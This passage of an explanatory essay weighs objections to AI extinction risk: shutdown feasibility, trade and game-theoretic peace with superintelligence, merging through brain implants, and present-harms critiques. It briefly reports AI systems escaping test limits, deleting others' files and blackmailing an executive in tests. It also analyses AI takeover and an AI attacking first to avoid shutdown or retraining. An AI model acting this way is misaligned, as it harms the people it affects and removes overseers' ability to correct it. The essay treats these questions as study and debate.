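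But copies need hardware. The largest models run on specialized chips that are difficult to make, and Cappelen and colleagues note proposals to monitor these chips and restrict their use. A stolen or downloaded copy on a few machines may also be too slow to do much harm. This makes a general shutdown more feasible than it would be for a computer virus that runs on any laptop, but governments would have to set up the monitoring in advance.

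### Would an early failure warn people?

People may be more willing to switch a dangerous system off after something has gone wrong. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that an AI accident could persuade governments to ban dangerous research and give them an obvious point on which to agree. The Hindenburg disaster ended the development of passenger airships, and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island greatly hindered nuclear power in the United States, although it injured nobody. However, no country has banned cars, even though they kill more than a million people a year.

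An accident is more likely to lead to a ban if it is large, if AI clearly caused it, and if developers couldn't have prevented it with a small change. These conditions are hard to meet together because small accidents are more likely but easier to dismiss, and developers can nearly always suggest a small change. No ban followed when OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

If accidents can save humanity, preventing them might be dangerous. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher but wouldn't stop her from falling eventually, so it would be kinder to refuse and let her break an ankle. Their argument about AI has the same structure:

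1. A serious safety failure will happen at some point.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the result is likely to be.
3. Safety work delays the first failure until AI is more powerful.
4. People shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse.

The conclusion is that people shouldn't do the safety work. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne present the argument as a puzzle and invite readers to find the false premise. An optimist can deny that failure is certain, because safety may improve faster than the danger grows. They reply that every safeguard depends on fallible people or equipment, that near-perfect safety is much harder to achieve than destruction, and that even briefly falling behind the danger could be disastrous. Someone else might accept that failure is certain but hope to limit the damage. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne answer that measures to limit damage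 face the same difficulties.

Another reply is that the argument pays too much attention to the first failure. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne discuss a terrorist who plans to blow up a village, then a town and then a city. If only the village can be saved, saving it means that the first attack will be the larger one on the town. They agree that saving the village is obviously right, but they think AI may be different because an early disaster could lead people to prevent the later ones.

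The disagreement depends on whether an early disaster is more likely to make people stop for good than safety work is to prevent a later one. Safety work does more harm than good only in that case. Suppose that without safety work, an early failure kills 10,000 people and has a 30% chance of leading to a permanent halt. If there is no halt, a later failure kills all eight billion. Safety work prevents the early failure and has a 10% chance of preventing the later one too. Expected deaths are then about 5.6 billion without safety work and 7.2 billion with it. Swapping the two percentages swaps the totals.

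There is little reason to be confident that a disaster would have that effect. Cappelen and colleagues point out that none of the historical bans and slowdowns they mention has lasted close to the thousands of years they have in mind. A near-accident might also frighten people enough to serve as the warning, without the deaths, if investigators published exactly what had almost happened.

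## Would a superintelligence leave people alone or trade with them?

Some people accept that nobody could switch off a superintelligence, but still don't expect it to harm them. They argue that it wouldn't bother to exterminate people, just as people don't bother to exterminate ants. They think it could go to space, which has far more energy and raw material than Earth. Others expect it to stay and trade with people, because it would need them to run the power stations and repair the hardware.

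The ants analogy is less comforting than it sounds. Hardly anyone wants to wipe out ants, but a builder will still pour foundations over a nest. People could also do more to a superintelligence than ants can do to people, since they could build a second one to compete with it. Even a machine with no interest in people might therefore have a reason to stop them.

Cappelen and colleagues call this hope "AI indifference". They agree that humanity could survive alongside a machine that cared only about obscure mathematics or exploring space. But most projects a machine might pursue use scarce resources. And if a machine did leave without harming anyone, its makers would try again to build one that stayed, so even repeated departures might not make anyone safer.

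Cappelen and colleagues also describe a world in which AI takes over the Earth and lets people live in a kind of wildlife refuge. People would survive but permanently lose control of their future.

### Comparative advantage

The best reason to expect trade is the theory of comparative advantage, which the economist David Ricardo made famous in 1817. Suppose a machine can make 100 gears or 100 bolts an hour, while a person can make one gear or two bolts. The machine is far better at both, but each gear costs it one bolt that it could have made instead. Each gear costs the person two bolts. Both sides therefore gain at any price between one and two bolts per gear. At a price of 1.5 bolts, they do as follows:

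| | Without trade | With trade |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Person, in 3 hours | 3 gears | 6 bolts, exchanged for 4 gears |
| Machine, in 2.4 minutes | 4 bolts | 4 gears, exchanged for 6 bolts |

The person would gain just as much from trade if the machine could make a million gears or a million bolts an hour, because the machine would still give up one bolt for every gear it made. This is why the theory of comparative advantage seems to imply that people will have a place in the economy however capable machines become.

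However, the theory compares trading with not trading, and a powerful machine might also be able to take what it wants. In this example, the machine can gain at most one bolt from each hour of the person's work, because it gives up making at least one bolt to produce the gears it trades for two. Now suppose the land and energy that keep the person alive could run another machine that makes 50 units an hour. Taking them would gain the machine 50 units an hour, while even forcing the person to work for nothing would gain it only two. If the machine had to use up 100,000 units in a fight for the land, it would be better off after about 85 days than if it had kept trading.

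The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known proponents of the argument for AI risk, gives two real examples in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024) of comparative advantage failing to protect the weaker side. Horses were sent to the glue factory once there were cars, because it wasn't always profitable to feed them, and Europeans took Native Americans' land.

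### Wages when machines can do every job

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out what people would earn if computers could do all economically valuable work. Computing power is limited, so a person who does a job saves the computing power that a machine would have used. If the machine would have needed α units, and each unit adds A to the economy's output, the job is worth at most

A × α.

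In the example above, a person who makes two bolts in an hour saves 1.2 minutes of machine time, so their hourly wage is the value of that time. That wage is above zero, and Restrepo finds that average wages would be higher than they were before machines could do everything.

Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, which the economy can't keep growing without (energy production is a likely example), from supplementary work, such as crafts and hospitality. Machines eventually take on every kind of bottleneck work, though people may still do some of it alongside them. People may keep some supplementary work to themselves because, in Fortune's (2026) account of the paper, much of what they do isn't important enough to bother replacing. The economists Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, connect this with the ants. Even ants might have something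 to sell to a being with better uses for its time.

Restrepo also corrects a common misreading of Ricardo, which holds that each side must specialize, so people would keep some essential job. When one side is enormous, it makes both goods and its costs set the price. If only people did some essential job, their output would limit economic growth, so machines take the job over. Computing power keeps growing but the contribution of human labour doesn't, so labour's share of total income falls towards zero.

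If everyone stopped working in Restrepo's model economy, output would hardly fall, which counts against the idea that a superintelligence would need people. The wages also depend on a competitive market in which everyone is paid for what they contribute, so we can't use the model to predict whether a machine would pay people or rob them.

### Peace through contracts

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, tackle that question with game theory. They think present law makes conflict likely. An AI system is its owner's property, and an owner who finds that it has the wrong goals will want to shut it down or retrain it. The system then has a reason to strike first, which gives people a reason to strike before it does. Salib and Goldstein illustrate this with the following payoffs:

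| | AI attacks | AI ignores people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **People attack** | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| **People ignore AI** | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

An attack by people includes shutting down or retraining the AI, and an attack by AI is anything that would permanently disempower people. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. It gets 5,000 rather than 3,000 if the other side leaves it alone, and 1,000 rather than 0 if the other side attacks. This makes the situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if they had left each other alone.

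A peace treaty wouldn't solve the problem, because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack. Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, much as corporations can. A system could then sell people a vaccine in return for computing time, and if either side broke a deal that small, a court could enforce it. Suppose each deal is worth 3 points to each side, and they can keep trading until one attacks. After 1,667 deals, each side has earned 5,001 points, more than it could have got by attacking.

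Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and suggest that it would only increase the number of deals required. That isn't always true. Suppose each deal is worth only a fraction δ of the one before, because the AI is impatient or because trade might break down. All the deals together are then worth

3/(1 − δ),

which is more than 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. If there is more than a 0.06% chance per deal that trade will end, no number of deals is enough. The payoffs are only illustrative, and larger gains from each deal would make the condition easier to meet. But the model also fixes the prize for attacking at 5,000, although people who had grown rich through trade would have more to steal.

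Even when trade is better for both sides, each has to trust the other, because an AI that expects an attack does better by attacking too. If a lifetime of trade is worth 6,000, the AI should trade only if it thinks the chance that people will attack is below 50%. If trade is worth 30,000, that threshold rises to about 96%. Salib and Goldstein therefore recommend granting the rights early, while people can still easily control AI. Giving up some of that control is then a real sacrifice, which makes it a believable sign that people intend to cooperate.

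### The balance of power

The argument applies to AI systems that Salib and Goldstein call moderately powerful. People can switch off a weaker system, and a much stronger one could defeat them while losing almost nothing. The range between the two may be wide, and Salib and Goldstein think it could include some superintelligent systems.

In their example, a war would destroy 20% of all resources, and each side has an even chance of winning. Each can expect to end up with half of the remaining 80%, or 40%, so both prefer any peaceful division that gives each of them more than 40%. If the AI instead had a 99% chance of winning and the war would destroy only 1%, it could expect about 98%, so it would accept peace only if people kept less than about 2%. The share it has reason to leave them approaches zero as its chance of winning approaches certainty and the share of resources war would destroy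 approaches zero.

Salib and Goldstein suggest ensuring that war would bring heavy losses, for instance with a system that would cripple advanced chip production if AI took over. They would also forbid AI systems from improving themselves without human oversight and deny them a right to copy themselves.

Peace also depends on which resource the AI is short of. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI that wants only to discover prime numbers. If it is short of chips, people don't compete with it, because they don't need specialized chips to live. It can hire them to look after its servers and spend its own computing time on primes. If it is short of energy, people use up what it needs, and it would do better to seize the power supply and "let humans starve in the dark." The energy case is like that of the machine that could make 50 units an hour with a person's land and energy.

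Trade could also make a moderately powerful system rich enough to become overwhelmingly powerful. Salib and Goldstein answer that without rights the conflict would have come at once, so rights can at worst delay it. But a delayed conflict could be much worse for people, as they acknowledge, and they assume that the situation is a prisoner's dilemma. If people could have kept control without granting rights, granting them might create a new danger.

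Their argument partly matches the lay objection. It gives a serious reason to think people and AI could live in peace, but only if governments change the law and neither side becomes much stronger than the other.

### The cost of sparing humanity

If a superintelligence had nothing to gain from trade and nothing to fear from war, people might still hope that it would spare them because doing so would cost so little. Earth receives only a tiny share of the Sun's light. If r is Earth's radius and d its distance from the Sun, the share is

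πr²/4πd² ≈ 0.00000000045.

A machine that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could leave a gap for Earth and lose less than a billionth of its energy.

Yudkowsky replies that the machine would still have to give something up, even if it were very little. The same share of the businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77, and Arnault won't send you $77 unless he wants to, even though he can easily afford it. Similarly, a machine that didn't care about people at all would have no reason to leave the gap.

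Some readers objected that Arnault has given millions to charity. One suggested a different comparison: Arnault takes over your small company and makes a fortune from it, and you then ask him for $77 a year to live on. Many rich people would agree to that. Humanity would similarly be asking a machine it had made to let it keep something it already had.

The best answer to Yudkowsky comes from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who has argued that a superintelligence might care about people a little. A machine willing to give up one billionth of its energy to keep humanity alive would leave a gap for sunlight to reach Earth, because doing so would take less than half that much energy. Yudkowsky is right that the size of the solar system can't save people from a machine with no concern for them, but it greatly reduces how much the machine would need to care.

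A machine that cared slightly about people might still not spare them. Leaving a gap for sunlight to reach Earth would take less than a billionth of its energy only once it had the rest of the Sun's output. While it was still confined to Earth, the land and energy that people use could be much of what it could reach. If people were likely to build a rival, leaving them alone could also lose the machine far more than sunlight. And it might care slightly about many other things that compete for the same resources, such as preserving earlier AI systems.

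A superintelligence might also care about people in a way they wouldn't like. If its concern were slight, it could keep everyone alive indoors and use the rest of the planet for something else. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts, roughly 1/200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Some critics of Christiano worry that a machine with a trace of human kindness might also have a trace of human cruelty.

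### What evidence could help

Salib and Goldstein cite a 1999 review in which about twice as many studies linked trade with peace as found the opposite. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have had less religious violence. In a randomized experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But all this evidence concerns groups of people with similar abilities, and a superintelligence would be far more capable than anyone it traded with.

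Evidence from AI systems is even thinner. Yudkowsky doubts that developers will build easygoing machines that stop once they have enough, and cites a 2024 test of OpenAI's o1-preview. The model's task was to break into some software, but the software had failed to start. The model found a flaw in the test system, started a new copy of the software and made it print the secret text it was looking for. This suggests that training on hard problems makes models persistent, but it doesn't show that they would seek unlimited resources, since the model was only trying to finish its task.

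Researchers could let AI agents trade repeatedly with weaker partners, then give the agents a chance to seize the partners' goods without punishment. They could also measure how much of its own score an agent will give up to spare a bystander. In one discouraging case, an agent in Gray Swan's test deleted another team's file to free up storage.

Good test results would be hard to interpret, because today's agents may recognize a test and developers can still retrain them. Grace points out that even very bad people mostly behave acceptably because it is in their interest, but thinks incentives probably work for a narrower range of goals when the agent is more capable. An agent that trades fairly while people can punish it may behave differently when they can't.

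## Could people stay safe by merging with AI?

The balance of power between people and AI would matter less if they were on the same side. In a 2017 blog post called "The Merge", Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, argued that two species that both want to dominate the planet will come into conflict. He wanted people and AI to become one team, and thought a merge was probably the best outcome people could hope for. He used the word very loosely, to include both putting electrodes in the brain and just becoming close friends with a chatbot. He thought the merge had already begun, because phones and social media influence so much of what people do and feel.

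At least three different things go by this name:

- *Relying on AI tools*: people leave more and more of their remembering, planning and writing to an assistant on a phone or computer.
- *Brain-computer interfaces*: a device reads signals from the brain, or writes signals to it, to connect it with a computer.
- *Replacement*: artificial parts gradually take over the brain's work, or a computer runs a copy of the whole brain, which is known as uploading.

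More than a billion people already rely on AI tools to some extent, and nobody has replaced or uploaded a human brain. Brain-computer interfaces fall somewhere between these two forms of merging. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expects tiny robots to connect people's brains to the cloud in the 2030s. Elon Musk founded the implant company Neuralink in 2016, partly so that people could keep up with AI. In January 2026 Merge Labs, an interface company that Sam Altman co-founded, raised $252 million from OpenAI and other investors.

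*The Merge*, Vance's cover story for LIFE magazine, describes Neuralink's first patient, Noland Arbaugh, as having AI fused into his brain. Arbaugh is paralysed from the neck down, and since January 2024 his implant has let him move a cursor by thinking about where it should go. The implant has changed his life, but it connects him to a computer much as a mouse connects everyone else.

### A notebook as part of the mind

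*The Extended Mind*, a 1998 paper by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, gives the best argument that tools can literally become part of a person. It imagines Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address in the notebook. Inga, who has a normal memory, remembers it. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so it is part of his mind. It qualifies because he always has it with him, can consult it easily and automatically trusts what is in it.

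In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), Clark applies the idea to current systems. People have always used tools to think, and the fear that a new tool will make them stupid goes back at least to Plato's worries about writing. Clark points out that human Go players became more inventive after seeing unfamiliar moves from AI programs, but he also wants people to learn which tools to trust.

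If Clark and Chalmers are right, many people have already begun to merge with AI. But their argument only partly matches the objection, because it concerns where a mind ends rather than whether an AI system is safe. The notebook that Otto uses as his memory in their example has no goals. If an AI assistant had goals, relying on it would be more like using a notebook in which a stranger could change the entries overnight. Trusting it as automatically as Otto trusts his notebook would then be a weakness. The less he checked the assistant, the stronger the case for counting it as part of his mind, but the less likely he would be to notice that it was misaligned.

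### From a shared body to shared interests

As a reply to the argument for AI risk, the case for merging has to go roughly like this:

1. People and AI will share a body, or at least form a single system, so the AI can't destroy people without destroying itself.
2. The AI will therefore share people's interests.
3. The combined system will be as fast and capable as any separate AI, so no separate AI can overpower it.
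4. So people will keep control of their future.

The first step is doubtful for any AI system that runs in a data centre. An implant might connect someone's brain to it, but the system would keep running after that person died, just as a website does when a user dies. Even if the AI did depend on a human body, it would only have a reason to keep the body alive, not to do what the person wanted.

Sharing a body doesn't guarantee shared interests. A tumour can kill a patient even though it shares their body and nearly all of their genes. Connecting an AI system to a brain wouldn't correct a wrong goal. If the interface could read intentions, the system might learn that its user was about to switch it off. If the interface could also send signals to the brain, the system might be able to change the user's mind. The AI therefore has to be safe before anyone merges with it, which requires solving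 much of the alignment problem first.

A defender could answer that the human would supply all the goals and the AI only the skills. An artificial arm has no goals, and an artificial memory needn't have any either. This seems possible, and it is the best version of the second step. But an AI that was safe for its user might still endanger other people. A general who wanted to conquer a continent would be more dangerous with a perfectly obedient AI implant. People with these implants would also have to compete successfully with separate AI systems that did pursue goals, so the argument still depends on the third step.

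### Ten bits per second

Musk thinks the third step is mainly a problem of bandwidth, because people can't output information fast enough with their fingers. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*, he imagines people communicating 10, 100 or even 1,000 times faster than normal. The listener would also need an implant to keep up.

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, by the neuroscientists Zheng and Meister (2024), argues that fingers aren't the main limit. It measures human behaviour in bits per second, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. In the game Twenty Questions, one player thinks of something and another tries to guess it. Twenty well-chosen questions can pick out one of about a million possibilities (2²⁰). If the first player took a few seconds to think of the thing, their thinking produced about 20 bits in that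 time, or no more than about 10 bits per second.

They do a similar calculation for a skilled typist who types 120 words a minute, or two words a second. English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit of information, because a reader can often guess the next one. At five letters a word, the typist's rate is

2 × 5 × 1 = 10 bits per second.

The fingers might limit typing speed, so Zheng and Meister also looked at tasks in which people mostly take in information. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so identifying one takes about 65 bits. One record-holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds, a rate of about 12 bits per second. Competitors also tend to spend about as long studying the cube as turning it. If their hands were the bottleneck, turning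 should take much longer.

The figure of 10 bits per second is a rough average. Zheng and Meister's examples run from about 5 for memorizing binary digits to as much as 50 for recognizing objects. For speech they give 13 by the typist's method, while another study of 17 languages found 39. Even the highest of these rates is tiny compared with that of the eye, which takes in more than a billion bits per second, or of a typical American home's internet connection, which Zimmer (2024) puts at 262 million. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, and suggest that he could use a telephone instead.

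### What implants have achieved

So far the results fit that prediction quite well. In the usual test, people select targets on a screen with a cursor and are scored on both speed and accuracy. According to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*, the best result in a 2017 Stanford University study was 3.7 bits per second. ElonX's *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?* reports that Arbaugh reached 9.51 in 2024, with only about 15% of the electrodes working. Antipov's *Рекорд мозга. Neuralink заявила* (2026) reports that Neuralink announced a record of 11.32 bits per second in October 2026.

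Musk predicted in 2024 that the company would beat the world record by orders of magnitude, and mentioned a figure of 100. The record has risen by 19% since Arbaugh's result and is now about the rate people reach with an ordinary mouse. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) gives that rate as 8 to 10 bits per second for people without disabilities, while *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* measured 4.8 to 6.4. Laboratories use different tasks, so these figures are only roughly comparable. The same comparison found only 0.3 to 0.5 bits per second for Brainfingers, an interface that doesn't require surgery.

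Speech looks more impressive. 凤凰网's *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026) reports that a Neuralink participant with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses people, produced 75 words a minute in the first week of use. About one word in 17 was wrong. At six characters a word (counting the space) and one bit per character, this is

75 × 6 × 1 / 60 = 7.5 bits per second.

| Activity | Approximate bits per second |
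| --- | --- |
| Typing through an implant, 22 words a minute | 1.8 |
| Speaking through a Neuralink implant, 75 words a minute | 7.5 |
| Skilled typing, 120 words a minute | 10 |
| Neuralink's cursor record | 11.3 |
| Memorizing a shuffled pack of cards, record speed | 18 |

The first row comes from Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*, which describes a person with a spinal cord injury who typed 110 characters a minute.

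Implants have improved most in accuracy and ease of use. 江流川 (2026), in *让渐冻症患者开口的马斯克，还不是第一名*, points out that a team at the University of California, San Francisco reached 78 words a minute in 2023, and that Neuralink hasn't said whether its own figure of 75 is an average or a peak. But a Stanford system from 2023 got 23.8% of words wrong with a 125,000-word vocabulary, while Neuralink's got 5.8% wrong with a vocabulary of the same size. Another man with ALS has used an implant from the University of California, Davis for more than 3,800 hours at home. Constantin (2026), in *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy*, reports that he works full time and doesn't need researchers to help him use it. These are wonderful results for people who had lost the ability to speak, but a comfortable speed for a spoken presentation is about 160 words a minute, so the implants haven't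 yet fully restored normal speech, let alone improved on it.

### Would more electrodes help?

An implant company can reasonably answer that its devices will get better. In *Think Fast*, Neuralink's rival Paradromics claims more than 200 bits per second for its implant. But Paradromics (2026) obtained this figure by playing sounds to sheep and using recordings from their brains to work out which sounds they had heard. This is a good test of how much information the device can pick up, but it didn't involve deliberate communication.

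Jiang (2026) explains in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds* that a device may record a huge number of signals, but software can interpret only some of them, and the person means to express only some of what the software finds. Someone about to speak, for example, may have several words in mind and reject all but one. More electrodes help a device identify the right word, but they don't necessarily help the person choose the next one faster.

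Angle, in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, makes a similar point with a speed camera. A number plate contains little information, but the camera still needs a sharp picture to read it. Angle, who runs Paradromics and has a commercial interest in interfaces with high data rates, argues that people will want them because seeing the Grand Canyon is better than reading a description of it. But Angle also puts human behaviour at only 10 to 50 bits per second, and says a 1959 modem could transmit everything a person decided to do.

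Zheng and Meister's estimate doesn't rule out faster communication, because all their measurements come from people using ordinary bodies. Jiang accepts that the brain may contain a faster stream of plans or ideas that never gets out, but doubts that it could be thousands of times faster, partly because brain rhythms have stayed much the same in mammals whose brains differ enormously in size. That is suggestive, but Jiang presents no new experiments. A good test would be whether two people with implants could exchange new information, and use it correctly, several times faster than by talking.

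Even if Musk's hopes came true, people would struggle to match AI systems for speed. Suppose an implant let someone communicate at 1,000 bits per second, and a language model wrote 50 words per second. At six characters per word and one bit per character, the measure used for the typist, the model would produce 300 bits per second, less than the person. But a company running 10,000 copies of the model would produce three million bits per second.

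### The human part as a bottleneck

People may not need to match AI's speed to control it. A president can start or stop a war with one word. If AI systems reliably told people what their options were and carried out their decisions, 10 bits per second might be plenty. This is a good reply to the bandwidth problem, but it again assumes that the AI is already aligned.

It also assumes that people would stay in charge even when that became a disadvantage. Yampolskiy has argued that the human part of a combined system would contribute less and less as the AI improved, until it became a bottleneck and somebody eventually removed it. For example, suppose a project takes ten hours, one for human decisions and nine for machine work. Suppose also that the machine, at today's speed, could make those decisions as well and as quickly as a person.

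| Speed of the machine | Person and machine | With an implant that doubles the person's speed | Machine alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Today's | 10 hours | 9.5 hours | 10 hours |
| 10 times faster | 1.9 hours | 1.4 hours | 1 hour |
| 100 times faster | 65 minutes | 35 minutes | 6 minutes |

Human decisions take up little of the total time at first, but they take up more than 90% of it once the machine is 100 times faster. The implant helps, but the pair is still about six times slower than the machine alone. A company or an army in a hurry would be tempted to do without the person.

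The assumption that the machine decides equally well matters because a person who makes better decisions is worth waiting for. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. Working together usually improved the result when people were better than the AI, but tended to worsen it when the AI was better. Teams also did better at creating things, such as text, than at making decisions.

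A newer experiment found a much larger loss. In a 2026 study in *Nature Medicine*, Andrew Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems. Language models working alone identified a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in less than 35%, no better than people who used their usual methods, such as a search engine. Some left out important details and others overlooked a correct suggestion, and typing faster would not have helped much with either problem.

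These experiments measured accuracy, but there are other reasons to keep people involved. A judge may be slower than a machine and still be worth having, because citizens can hold a judge responsible. People could also pass laws requiring human approval. They would then be relying on those laws to control the machines, much as they would with a ban on dangerous research, and every country would have to resist the temptation to cheat.

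### Whether the person would survive

Replacement could remove this bottleneck by making the human part faster. Chalmers gives the most careful defence of replacement in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He thinks that in a world with superintelligent machines, people would face extinction, isolation, inferiority or integration, and that integration would probably require them to upload themselves. Uploading could be gradual. Suppose doctors replace 1% of Dave's brain each month with circuits that do exactly the same job. If Dave survives each monthly operation, he survives all 100, with an entirely artificial brain at the end.

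Chalmers argues that Dave would probably stay conscious throughout the gradual replacement. Otherwise, his experience would have to disappear suddenly after one tiny replacement, or fade away while he sincerely insisted that nothing had changed. Both seem implausible, although neither is impossible. This argument comes closest to a full scholarly version of the lay objection, since Chalmers argues that people could join the machines and still be themselves.

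The philosopher Susan Schneider is much less confident. In *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (Nautilus, 2019), she warns that people who enhance themselves too much might end their own lives without realizing it. Kurzweil compares a person to the pattern water makes as it flows past rocks, which stays the same while the water changes. On this view, a computer with the right pattern would be the same person.

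Schneider objects with the example of Jake Sullivan, a character in Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*. Jake has a brain tumour and pays a company to copy his mind into an android. After the scan, he is horrified to find that he is still in his old body and dying. He and the android both have his pattern, but they can't both be Jake Sullivan. If pattern isn't enough, perhaps a person must also follow a continuous path through space and time. On that view, the android is only a copy, because only the original Jake follows such a path.

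This objection is strong against scanning and copying but weak against gradual replacement, because there is only ever one Dave, and he follows a continuous path from the first operation to the last. Schneider also worries that artificial circuits might not be capable of consciousness, or that a person might essentially be a particular living brain, and both worries do apply to Dave. Even if each small replacement preserves him, all of them together might not, just as a heap of sand survives losing one grain but not losing them all.

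Derek Parfit argued that people should care less about whether they survive than about whether someone in the future will have their memories, plans and character, even if that person isn't strictly them. On that view, Jake could take some comfort in the android. But if Schneider's worries are right and everybody uploads to avoid extinction, the uploading itself will make humanity extinct.

Safety also requires more than Dave's survival. At the end of 100 months he thinks exactly as he did before, so he is no match for a superintelligence. A faster computer might let him think more quickly, but to keep up he would probably have to redesign his own mind repeatedly. Each redesign could change his values, so he would face the same problem as Salib's paperclip-making AI, which couldn't be sure its successor would share its goals.

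### Which would come first

Merging can prevent a catastrophe only if it happens before dangerous AI systems exist, and medical research is necessarily slow. Neuralink plans to recruit about six people for its speech study. According to 凤凰网, the study will primarily measure whether the device or the surgery harms them within 12 months, and secondarily how well they can speak. A healthy person has much less to gain from brain surgery than someone who can't speak, so doctors should want even stronger evidence before operating on healthy people.

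Even a perfect implant would take a long time to reach many people. Suppose a surgical robot can do ten operations a day, 250 days a year. Hospitals would need 3,200 of these robots to give implants to just 1% of humanity, or about 80 million people, within ten years. Kokotajlo and Lifland both expect superintelligence in less than ten years.

Uploading is much further away. In 2024 scientists published a complete map of the connections in an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, roughly 600,000 times as many, and a map alone isn't enough to run one on a computer. Bostrom has also warned that research on copying brains could backfire, because engineers might learn enough from it to build a powerful new kind of AI before they could copy any particular person.

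Advanced AI could speed all this up, perhaps enormously. But people would first have to trust a very powerful AI system to design devices for their own brains. Merging is therefore a poor plan for making AI safe, though people may well choose to merge once AI is safe.

### Using interfaces in alignment research

Interfaces could still help with safety in a more modest way. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault et al., 2024) surveys ways neuroscience might make AI safer, including training AI systems on recordings of brain activity as well as on what people write. A person's brain often registers that something is wrong before they say so, and sometimes when they wouldn't have said so at all. An AI agent that could detect this might stop before it did something its user disliked.

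Researchers may be able to collect some of this data without surgery. Meta trained a system to read text from the brain activity of nine volunteers, who typed about 22,000 sentences in total while a scanner measured the magnetic fields from their brains. Each volunteer spent ten hours in the scanner. Scanning like this isn't practical for everyday use, but a laboratory could use similar recordings to study how people react to an AI system's mistakes.

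Jiang's distinction between what software can detect and what a person means to express also applies here. Someone on a diet may feel a strong desire for cake and decide not to have any. A system that used brain signals to learn what people want might conclude that they should have the cake. Its developers would still have to work out how to make it give more weight to the decision than to the desire.

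## Do present harms deserve the attention instead?

"Other priorities" was the most common reason for disagreeing with the 2023 extinction statement, and it covers several claims. Some people think that war or climate change is more dangerous than AI. Some think that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI already does, or that such talk mainly helps AI companies. Others think the real danger is people who misuse AI.

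### What the critics say

*AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, a 2023 Scientific American essay by Alex Hanna and Emily Bender, describes the best-known present harms, including wrongful arrests, surveillance, deepfake pornography, and discrimination in housing and criminal justice. These harms already have victims. In 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a theft he had nothing to do with, because face recognition software had matched him to the wrong photograph.

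In June 2023 the journal *Nature* published an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". As Swoboda and colleagues summarize it, the editorial argued that talk of doomsday encourages countries to race each other, which brings AI companies investment and weakens calls for regulation. It also argued that such talk lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the debate.

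Timnit Gebru has called the extinction story a diversion, and distrusts people who invest heavily in AI companies while warning that AI could end the world. Gebru and Torres trace the effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost anything a person can, back to the twentieth-century eugenics movement. They argue that this effort harms marginalized groups, and that its leaders use the language of safety to avoid accountability. They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks instead. If developers did so, they would not build the systems that the standard argument is about, so these critics and the people who fear extinction have more in common than either side usually admits.

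Thorstad's version of the objection is about the side effects of focusing on existential risk. According to Swoboda and colleagues, Thorstad wrote in 2024 that companies use existential risk to look responsible without addressing the harm they cause now, and that politicians use it to hide their own failures. In *Blog update*, Thorstad (2024) lists distraction as one of four harms of trying to reduce existential risk, along with surveillance, delayed technology and inequality, but also says that such efforts have important benefits.

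Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) make the most careful peer-reviewed case in *AI and the falling sky*. They argue that companies have a conflict of interest when they lead debates about the ethics of their own products, and that concern for people in the distant future can become an excuse for neglecting poor people today. But they conclude that society should take existential risk seriously alongside other urgent problems, so their paper matches the lay objection only in part. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) takes a similar position.

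*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) makes the full scholarly version of this objection. It argues that present harms are the real danger, and that 60 years without recursive self-improvement or strategic misalignment should make people more sceptical of a catastrophe soon. But for most of those years computers were far too simple to do either, so we would expect this record whether or not the danger is real. By the time the paper appeared, leading models had also blackmailed a fictional executive in tests.

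### The Distraction Argument

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the complaint about distraction as follows:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI (a) increases hype and investment, (b) lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they call for self-regulation, (c) lets companies frame public discussion around future risks, and (d) leads politicians to focus on laws for future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the real harm that AI causes today.
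3. So talk of existential risk distracts from that harm.

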